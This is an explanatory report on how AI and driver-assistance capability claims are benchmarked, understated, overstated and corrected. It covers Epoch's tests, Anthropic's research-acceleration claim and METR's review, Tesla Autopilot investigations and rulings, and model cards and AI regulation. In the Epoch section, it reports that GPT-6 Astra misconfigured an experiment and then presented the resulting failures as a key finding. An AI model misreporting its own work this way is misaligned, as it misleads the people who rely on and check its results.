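Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. A programmer who chose between them by the overall index would pick the model with the lower software engineering score.

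Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 such tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, and a score of 100 percent would mean that it could safely hand the task to the model. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for the highest average score, at 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

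Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65 percent doesn't mean that 65 percent of the work is ready to use. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their word limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who checked only whether the report was clear and complete might have missed the error.

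The average also leaves out some of what the models can do. Epoch dropped a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove every task that models pass, the results will include only failures, even if the models are improving rapidly.

In November, Epoch tested newer models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index, but on Epoch's work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

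A 17-point gap is large, but tests like this have few tasks. With 11 tasks, as in October, the gap could come from just two on which one model did almost everything right and the other almost everything wrong. The result is good evidence that models tied on the index can perform differently at Epoch, but weaker evidence about which model would do better at another company.

### Right once or right every time

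Most headline scores also measure how often a model is right on a single try, but people who use a model for the same job every day need to know how likely it is to be right every time.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that differ only in details such as names, order or layout. The researchers put each question to each model six times. From the results, they estimated how often a model would answer one question correctly four times in a row, and how often it would do so for all four questions in a family, which takes 16 correct answers.

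| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | 16 tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than 7 points apart on a single try but more than 29 points apart on the strictest measure.

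If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were scattered at random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70 percent of the time (0.978 to the power of 16). It does much better because it mostly fails the same few questions each time. Asking it again is a poor way to catch its mistakes because it will probably repeat them, but a user could learn which questions to avoid, or a developer could attach a warning to them. Across all the models, about half the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

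Users may find it hard to guess where the models fail. People did best on questions about images and worst on mathematics, logic and language, while the models did the opposite. About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers involved misreading an image. Someone who watches a model solve a hard logic puzzle could reasonably but wrongly assume that it can count the mugs in an image.

A firm that tests a tool on one phrasing of a question also learns only a little about how it will handle another. A model that failed one version of a question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others. On one spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, but very few failed the other three.

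These figures would also mislead if quoted as the models' everyday accuracy. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so ordinary questions should be easier. Even on these, the best models did better on a single try than people, who answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8 percent of the time. The researchers didn't ask anyone to answer 16 times, so nobody knows how consistent people would be. The headline "Leading model fails one in five families of easy questions" would be true of Gemini 4 Carbon, but readers who assume that people never make mistakes would underrate the model.

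Neither Epoch nor Kelly and colleagues studied how users respond to scores. Their work shows that a buyer who relies on a single score could choose badly, but they did not measure how many buyers do so.

### An understated claim about AI research

Companies have reasons to oversell their products, but a developer may prefer to understate an ability that raises safety concerns. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on its models. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI made the company's own research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." News outlets repeated this claim, including Benzinga in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), a report for investors.

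METR also read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

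The public statement was therefore true of the central estimate. It was an understatement because readers could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and because it left out the company's own doubt about whether the factor was below 2.

That line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches a threshold to it. According to Cotra's summary of the policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning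 threshold.

METR's estimate is also uncertain. Most of its team concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) leaves out much of this uncertainty. Its summary says Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks.

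Anthropic's own staff gave estimates that were further from the measurement. In informal polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's figure, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the results. But METR's trial with developers gives good reason not to take such a number at face value.

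Outsiders can't fully check METR's correction. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Readers couldn't verify the original claim either, but METR has less reason to understate the result than the organization that made that claim.

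METR's findings seem to have changed some people's expectations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) says that many readers now expected faster progress and that METR's own team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration. This is one commentator's impression, and it concerns forecasts, not reliance on any system. Regulators or investors may have acted differently in August because they read "not yet", but neither of METR's documents examines whether they did.

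Anthropic revised its position soon afterwards. In early November, it told prospective investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

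## Crash investigations, rulings and settlements over claimed capability

Benchmarks and clinical studies rarely show what users believed about a system. Crash investigators and courts can find out more, because they can read a car's logs, question its driver and make a company hand over documents. Their longest record is on Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". It contains good evidence that these names misled some people and that some drivers relied on the systems too much, but only weak evidence that the names caused the overreliance.

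### What the cars could do and what Tesla said

Autopilot kept a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle in front. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025) describes the optional packages Tesla also sold. Enhanced Autopilot could park the car, summon it to its owner and help on highways. The Full Self-Driving package added recognition of stop signs and traffic signals, and automatic steering on city streets.

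Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. These were Level 2 features, which steer and control speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over at any moment. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, and a Level 5 car could drive anywhere without help.

Tesla's marketing described a more capable system. According to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), a statement by the California Department of Motor Vehicles, Tesla advertised a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat." Tesla also claimed in a video on its website that this person was "only there for legal reasons."

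Tesla also made claims about the future. In October 2016, its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that every new Tesla had the hardware for Level 5, and the company's website carried a version of this claim until August 2024. The software was supposed to come later.

A driver who believes the car can already drive itself may stop watching the road, while one who expects a later update to add that ability may supervise the car perfectly but pay for something that never arrives. Thomas LoSavio, who later sued, paid $8,000 for the two packages in early 2017. He couldn't test the hardware claim because the software needed to test it didn't exist. In 2024, Musk told investors that Tesla would have to replace the computers of Full Self-Driving buyers who had an older version.

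### What drivers infer from a name

To study the effect of names alone, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by car insurers, surveyed more than 2,000 US drivers about five Level 2 systems without telling them who made the systems or how they worked (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a Name?*). Of those asked about Autopilot, 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other four names (Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPILOT Assist), at most 33 percent thought so. Six percent thought they could safely nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3 percent for the others.

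Cadillac designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving on certain highways, so most people thought it allowed less than it did. The names therefore led people to overestimate one system and underestimate another.

But Autopilot was already famous, so some people may have been responding to news stories or Tesla's advertising as well as the name. The laboratory experiments with invented systems avoid this problem, but they involve much lower stakes than driving.

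People who use these systems regularly can judge them from experience as well as by name. *Habits, Attitudes, and Expectations of Regular Users of Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2022) surveyed about 600 regular users for the Institute. It found that 53 percent of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of ProPILOT Assist users.

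Super Cruise has the more modest name, yet its users were the most comfortable. Driving hands-free every day may affect comfort more than the system's name does. Buyers also chose their own cars, so people who wanted a car to drive itself may have chosen the one that seemed closest to doing so.

### What crash investigators found

Two US agencies examine such crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for causes and makes recommendations, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates carmakers and can require recalls.

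In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB (2017) found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. It blamed the crash on the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It also faulted Autopilot's design for letting the Tesla driver disengage for so long.

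Investigators can tell from logs that someone stopped driving, but not why that person thought it was safe. A month before his crash, the Williston driver had posted a video of his car avoiding another truck and credited Autopilot. His own experience may have influenced him more than anything Tesla said.

A March 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, is even harder to blame on a false belief about the system. Autopilot steered a Model X into a highway barrier, killing the driver, who was probably playing a game on his phone. The NTSB (2020) again cited overreliance. But the driver had told his wife that Autopilot had previously steered toward the same barrier, so he had direct evidence of the fault and still took his attention off the road.

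*Additional Information Regarding EA22002 Investigation* (2024) describes NHTSA's review of 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. The agency set aside about half, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. Among 109 of these crashes with enough detail, the hazard would have been visible for at least 5 seconds before impact in 59 and at least 10 seconds in 19.

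NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It described a gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do, and suggested that the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust the system too much. The crash data support the claim about the gap better than the one about the name, because they show that drivers didn't react to hazards but include no comparison with drivers who had the same system under a plainer name.

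Investigators can also rule out overreliance. After a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Treating every crash with Autopilot engaged as evidence of too much trust would miscount cases like this.

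### Did the warnings correct the claim?

Tesla's main defense is that it told drivers to supervise the car. At a hearing in June 2024, its lawyers pointed to many disclosures and argued that "capability" referred to what the cars would do after future updates, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports.

This defense has some support. In a case that investors brought over Tesla's marketing, federal appeals judges accepted that the company had described its technology as needing a "fully attentive driver" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal*, 2025). Most owners also seem to have known that they had to stay in control. For *Awareness and utilization of the Autopilot*, Weßner (2016) surveyed 675 German Tesla owners on behalf of Tesla, which announced that 98 percent of them understood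 this.

But people don't always follow the rules they know, and a short survey for the manufacturer can't show how they drive. Six years later, 42 percent of the Autopilot users in the Insurance Institute's survey were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so the figures don't show a change over time. They suggest that a driver can answer correctly about supervision and still feel safe looking away.

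The warnings also conflicted with Tesla's other messages. An owner could read in the manual that the driver must pay attention, then watch the video that presented the driver as only a legal formality. The video gave owners a reason to take the manual's warning less seriously.

Warnings about the car's current limits didn't correct the claim about its future either. Rita Lin, the district judge in LoSavio's case, noted that someone could supervise the car as instructed and still believe it had all the hardware it needed to drive itself. Tesla's website also said that self-driving depended on software validation and regulatory approval, which could have made a technical delay look like a bureaucratic one. LoSavio's lawyers presented evidence that Tesla had never applied to California for approval of a vehicle at Level 3 or above.

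### The Benavides verdict and the cases that settled

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (凤凰网, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026).

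In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

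Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company. They asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit, applied to Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $129 million.

The judge dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation before the trial, so the jury decided whether the car's design was defective and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings. Electrek, a trade site openly critical of Tesla in this dispute, goes further and treats the verdict as proof that the company's marketing misled drivers. McGee did testify that he had trusted the technology too much, but he had a reason to say so, because blaming the car reduced his own share of the responsibility.

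A case over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez would have tested Tesla's marketing more directly. In February 2023, his Model S hit a fire truck on a California highway at 70 miles per hour while Autopilot was on. His family's lawsuit claimed that advertising had led him to believe the car "would drive itself." Tesla replied that he had ignored the manual and the in-car warnings. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that the judge ruled the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading" and let the case go to a jury, but that Tesla settled on confidential terms in September 2026.

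A trial would still have had to establish what the man had believed, even though he was dead. "Plausibly" was only the standard for letting the case proceed, not a finding that the name had misled him.

Settlements make the public record unrepresentative. Tesla won two jury trials over Autopilot in California in 2023. After losing the Benavides case, it settled at least four more cases within about six months. If a company settles the cases it expects to lose, the remaining verdicts understate how often it was at fault. It may also settle weak claims against it to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, which would make the remaining verdicts overstate how often it was at fault.

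### Changing the names

Regulators can make a company change a claim without proving that the claim caused a crash. Even so, Tesla didn't stop using "Autopilot" in its California marketing until more than three and a half years after the state's first complaint.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | The DMV opens an investigation |
| July 2022 | The DMV files its first complaint |
| November 2023 | The DMV files the accusations that go to a hearing |
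| June 2024 | A judge refuses to dismiss the case |
| July 2025 | A judge hears evidence for five days |
| December 2025 | The DMV rules that both names were misleading |
| February 2026 | The DMV confirms that Tesla has stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing |

Tesla had used the names since 2014 and 2016. It argued that the DMV had implicitly approved them by not objecting sooner, and that the state's rules violated its right to free speech (Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023)). An earlier objection from the DMV would have weakened the argument about implicit approval and reached buyers sooner.

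Tesla made part of the correction before the ruling. At some point after the November 2023 accusations, it replaced the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", so drivers can at least see from the name that they have to supervise the system.

The administrative judge called the use of "Autopilot" part of "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading ambiguity, and the original "Full Self-Driving" name "unambiguously false." The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The California DMV permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before it would suspend sales. The department's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla complied, so the DMV suspended neither license.

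Tesla then asked a California court to overturn the finding of false advertising, arguing that the DMV had never proved that customers were confused. But Electrek reported that a poll by Tesla's own expert found about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names. Even if the poll was sound, it doesn't show how many of those buyers then drove less carefully.

The DMV's order covered marketing, and neither of the agency's announcements mentions notifying existing owners. Someone who bought a Tesla in 2019 could still expect what the company had promised on its old website. NHTSA's process did reach existing owners. In December 2023, during the NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled more than 2 million US cars to add alerts and controls through a software update. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had been enough, partly because crashes had continued.

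In January 2026, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, and replaced the $8,000 purchase of Full Self-Driving with a $99 monthly subscription. It will be hard to find out whether dropping the Autopilot name made drivers more careful, because these changes may also have affected who uses which features.

### Who saw the claim?

A bad claim can distort trust only if someone encounters it, and this requirement was an obstacle for LoSavio's lawsuit. He wanted to bring a class action on behalf of thousands of Californians who had paid for Full Self-Driving. To do so, he had to show that the questions the buyers had in common outweighed those that differed from person to person.

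In August 2025, Judge Lin allowed a class action over Tesla's claim about its Full Self-Driving hardware. Tesla doesn't use traditional advertising or independent dealers, and its Autopilot page was the main written description of the packages. She therefore thought it reasonable to infer that nearly everyone who spent thousands of dollars on Full Self-Driving had read the hardware claim there.

Tesla responded that more than 11 million people visited its site in December 2019, but only about 14,000 visited the Autopilot page. Lin replied that this was the wrong comparison, since most visitors to the site weren't buying Full Self-Driving. The traffic figures don show how many buyers read the page. If 3,000 people bought Full Self-Driving that month, for example, all of them could have been among the page's visitors, but those visitors could also have been mostly owners and journalists.

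Lin rejected the same inference for Musk's prediction that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the United States. Musk had made the prediction only four times, and two of the posts had drawn about 300 and 2,300 responses. He had more than 200 million followers, but that number didn't show how many buyers had seen the posts.

On October 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out Lin's order because the three judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla’s Self-Driving Claims* (2026)). They didn't rule on whether the hardware claim was false, and LoSavio's own case continues. The drivers have asked the full court to clarify the standard for such class actions, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.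 Their request was apparently still pending in early December.

The ruling makes claims on websites harder to challenge than claims on packaging, which every buyer handles. A company that publishes an inflated figure on one of hundreds of web pages may face only individual lawsuits, which few buyers will bring because a lawyer would cost more than the software did.

Even proof that every buyer had seen the page wouldn't have shown what each of them believed. The test under California's consumer laws is whether a claim would matter to a reasonable consumer, not whether it changed a particular person's mind.

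### Two claims with numbers

People can disagree about what a name like "Autopilot" means. Two American cases involved numerical claims about capability, but only one of the figures would have been easy for a customer to test.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI tool that summarized patients' conditions and treatment. The company advertised a "severe hallucination" rate below 0.001 percent, or less than one seriously false statement per 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this rate was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing, and the two sides settled in September 2024 without a fine.

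Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was 98 percent accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had trained the tool mainly on academic writing, and that independent tests on general text had found it only 53 percent accurate. If its errors were equally common for human and AI text, the tool would wrongly flag about 47 of every 100 essays that students wrote themselves, instead of the 2 that the claim implied.

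| | Pieces | Workado |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Under 1 severe error per 100,000 | 98 percent accurate |
| Cases needed to test it | About 300,000 without an error | About 20 |
| What the authority required | Define any advertised measure and explain how Pieces calculated it, or have an independent auditor check it; warn customers of known risks | Have reliable evidence for any claim of effectiveness and keep it; email customers about the settlement |

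The figure of 300,000 comes from the same rule that Lijo uses for sampling an AI's work, with each summary treated as one chance for a severe error. A hospital that produced 300 summaries a day would have to check every one for nearly three years to reach that number. Refuting an exaggerated figure takes much less work. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a hospital that checked 3,000 summaries would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one severe error. Finding one would be very unlikely if the advertised rate were correct.

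Workado's customers could easily have checked its accuracy claim with 20 texts whose authors they knew. A detector with 98 percent accuracy would almost always classify at least 17 correctly, while one with 53 percent accuracy would do so about three times in 1,000.

The remedies fit these differences fairly well. Pieces could report a lower rate by counting fewer errors as severe, so hospitals needed to know how it defined "severe." Workado's customers could understand "98 percent accurate" without help, but they needed to hear that the evidence didn't support it. The FTC's final order, in August 2025, required the company to contact them directly. Of the remedies here, this one comes closest to fully revising a claim.

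Neither settlement shows how much harm the claims did. The Texas attorney general didn't have to identify a doctor who missed an error because of the advertised rate, and the FTC didn't have to count the students who were wrongly accused.

### What investigations leave out

Crash investigators can reconstruct events second by second, but they can't observe what the same driver would have done without the claim. Comparing drivers who had similar cars but were given different descriptions of what the cars could do, including drivers who never crashed, could provide some evidence. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry after linking 58 incidents to Full Self-Driving in a group of 2.88 million Teslas. That count is a good reason to investigate, but it can't be turned into a risk per mile without knowing how far people drove with the system on, or how often comparable drivers crashed without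 it.

Investigations also start from bad outcomes, which makes underuse almost invisible. Suppose a driver-assistance system would prevent ten crashes and cause four through overreliance for every 10,000 drivers who used it for a year. Of 20,000 owners, half use it and half leave it off because they have heard it is dangerous. Investigators will find the four crashes caused by overreliance. The ten crashes the system would have prevented among the other owners will look like ordinary accidents, even though leaving it off led to a net increase of six crashes.

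These numbers may make systems like Autopilot look better than they are. The Insurance Institute reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, so drivers who leave it off may lose mainly convenience. Underuse could do more harm in medicine. If staff ignore an improved sepsis alarm because they remember how badly the first version performed, a patient may get antibiotics too late and die. The hospital might then review the death as a delayed diagnosis without asking what the staff had heard about the alarm.

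## Documents and rules meant to keep claims testable and up to date

Investigators and courts usually correct a claim years after people have acted on it. Documents and rules could work earlier by making developers state how well a system performs before anyone relies on it. Examples include model cards (short records of a model's performance and limits), a rating scheme called the Trust Calibration Maturity Model, two articles of the European Union's AI Act, and the plans that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts for updates to medical AI. Developers who follow them disclose much of what a user needs to test a claim. But audits show that developers often leave out a system's limits, and there is very little evidence that people who rely on a system read such documents.

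| Instrument | What the developer states | Who can check it | What triggers a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Intended uses, test data, and results for different groups and conditions | Anyone with access to the model and the test data | A new release, if the developer chooses to update the card |
| Trust Calibration Maturity Model | How thoroughly someone has tested the system for one task | An expert who knows the system | A new task |
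| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Expected accuracy, the measures behind it, and known limits | Organizations that use the system, and public authorities | Reason to think that the system breaks the rules |
| FDA change control plan | Planned changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their effects | The FDA, when it authorizes the device | A planned update, or a new submission for other significant changes |

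### Model cards and system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a model card, a document of one or two pages, with every model they release. At the time, people were discovering serious errors in commercial systems only after those systems were in use. Some face recognition systems, for example, worked poorly for darker-skinned women. A model card lists the model's version, intended uses and unsuitable uses. It also describes the test data and gives results with confidence intervals, broken down by group and by conditions such as lighting.

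One sample card covers a program that detects smiles in photos. The smiles it reported were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Those errors would matter in a study of retirement homes, but hardly matter to someone looking for fun moments in holiday photos. The card also rules out using the program to judge people's emotions.

The other sample card compares two versions of a program that scores how toxic a comment is. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth treated them much more fairly. Anyone who judged the fifth version by the first version's results would underrate it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want a new card with every release, though developers don't have to write one.

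"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends public test data so that outsiders can repeat the tests. It acknowledges that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and that standard formats were unlikely to prevent misleading results any time soon. It also suggests outside audits.

A model card describes a model on its own, but people use products that combine the model with search tools, filters and other software. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Meta argued for documenting whole systems because risk depends on the data, the model and the product together. For example, a law firm needs to know how often its research tool fails to retrieve the right case, and the language model's card can't show that.

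System cards are supposed to fill this gap. But many are too general to act on, according to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), and others are incomplete or hard for outside auditors to understand. Developers also rarely update their documentation after major changes to a model's capabilities, training or safety measures.

### What developers leave out, and who reads the rest

The largest recent audit, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), covered about 97,500 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An AI bill of materials is a structured inventory of a model's components and documentation. These inventories usually had the required fields and basic model details, but the information that belongs in a model card was the least complete, with intended uses, technical limitations and safety risk assessments often missing or thin.

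The audit checked only whether developers had filled in a field, so any entry, however vague, would presumably count, even "may make mistakes" as a limitation. But many models on Hugging Face are probably experiments that nobody relies on, so documentation for widely used models may be better than the average.

*Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared model cards with a list of ethical requirements. The cards largely omitted detailed discussion of risks, only one reported on audits, and none mentioned certification. Readers would therefore usually have to rely on the developer's own account of the results.

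Evidence about how people use model cards is indirect. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards, found that the cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. This suggests that some people look at cards when they choose a model, but not that they read the limitations or use the model more carefully. Most people who download models are programmers, not the nurses and lawyers who will use the finished products. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) raises the related concern that cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

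In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most people never opened a source one click away from the answer they were judging. Ordinary users seem even less likely to look up a separate document. None of these studies tested whether reading a card helps people accept right answers and catch wrong ones.

### Rating how well someone has tested a system

In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) propose a rating to help users decide how much weight to give a claim. Most of these researchers work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center. An expert rates the AI system from 1 (not addressed) to 4 (comprehensive) on each of five dimensions, and the system must meet every criterion for a level to reach it.

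As examples, they rated ChatGPT with GPT-4 for answering questions about nuclear science. They also rated PhaseNet, which detects the arrival of earthquake waves in sensor recordings, for use on Italian data.

| Dimension | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of its performance | 2 | 3 |
| Measurement of bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
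| Usability | 3 | 1 |

In the Beta model, the performance rating reflects how much weight a claim deserves, not how high the claimed accuracy is. PhaseNet therefore scored higher than ChatGPT, even though it was expected to find only about 80 percent of the waves, give or take 5 percentage points. The researchers had that figure, with its uncertainty, for the exact task. ChatGPT did well on general science questions, but nobody had tested it systematically on nuclear science, and the only suitable public test had 100 questions.

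This distinction is useful but easy to miss. A buyer could take "level 3" to mean that PhaseNet is more accurate than a level 2 system. The expert who assigns the levels may also work for the developer, and Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that some criteria are subjective. They demonstrated the scheme but did not test whether it improves trust. The ratings for ChatGPT are also out of date because it now runs on newer models.

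### Accuracy duties in the EU

Model cards and maturity ratings are voluntary, but the AI Act will make some claims compulsory for "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their life, and it requires providers to declare how accurate the systems are and how they measured this (Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*).

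The declaration belongs in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what else they must contain, including the system's intended purpose, circumstances that could change its expected accuracy, and risks from foreseeable misuse. When appropriate, the provider must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The instructions are for deployers, the organizations that use the system, so a job applicant the system rejects may never see them.

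The act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional materials and sales statements, according to the definitions in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 13*. A provider that advertises a broad use therefore can't easily escape responsibility by describing a narrower one in the manual. Tesla's manual and marketing video conflicted in a similar way.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. A law firm's document review tool would probably fall outside both groups.

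One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had since published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025) explains that useful general criteria are hard to write because high-risk systems differ so much in their methods and purposes. Until there are better standards, a provider may have a lot of freedom to choose a flattering measure. That choice can matter a great deal, as the conflicting accuracy figures for Epic's sepsis model showed.

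The act also requires deployers to monitor the system. If using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it (European Commission's *Article 26*). A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers where applicable (European Commission's *Article 20*).

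An inflated accuracy figure seems to qualify, because Article 13 requires the instructions to be correct. But neither article specifies how many errors oblige a provider to withdraw a claim. A deployer's duty to stop using the system also depends on the danger, not on the gap between the stated accuracy and the results, so two hospitals could see the same errors and reach opposite decisions.

### Planning updates before they happen

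FDA guidance deals more directly with updates. The agency recommends that a "predetermined change control plan" describe the changes a manufacturer intends to make to a medical device's AI and how it will develop, validate and introduce them (FDA, 2024). The plan should also assess the effects of those changes (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*.

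Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the FDA can authorize an AI-enabled device and its planned changes together. The manufacturer then doesn't need a new submission for each of those changes, which McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* describes as the main attraction. A plan could also make claims more honest, because a manufacturer that commits to a test before it has the results can't switch to an easier one when the new version does badly.

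But if the plan tests only average accuracy, an update could pass and still add errors where doctors have stopped checking, as in the example by Bansal and colleagues. A better plan would also limit new errors on cases the old version got right and require notifying doctors before the update. The EU's Article 13 will similarly require instructions to list any performance changes that the provider planned when it first assessed the system.

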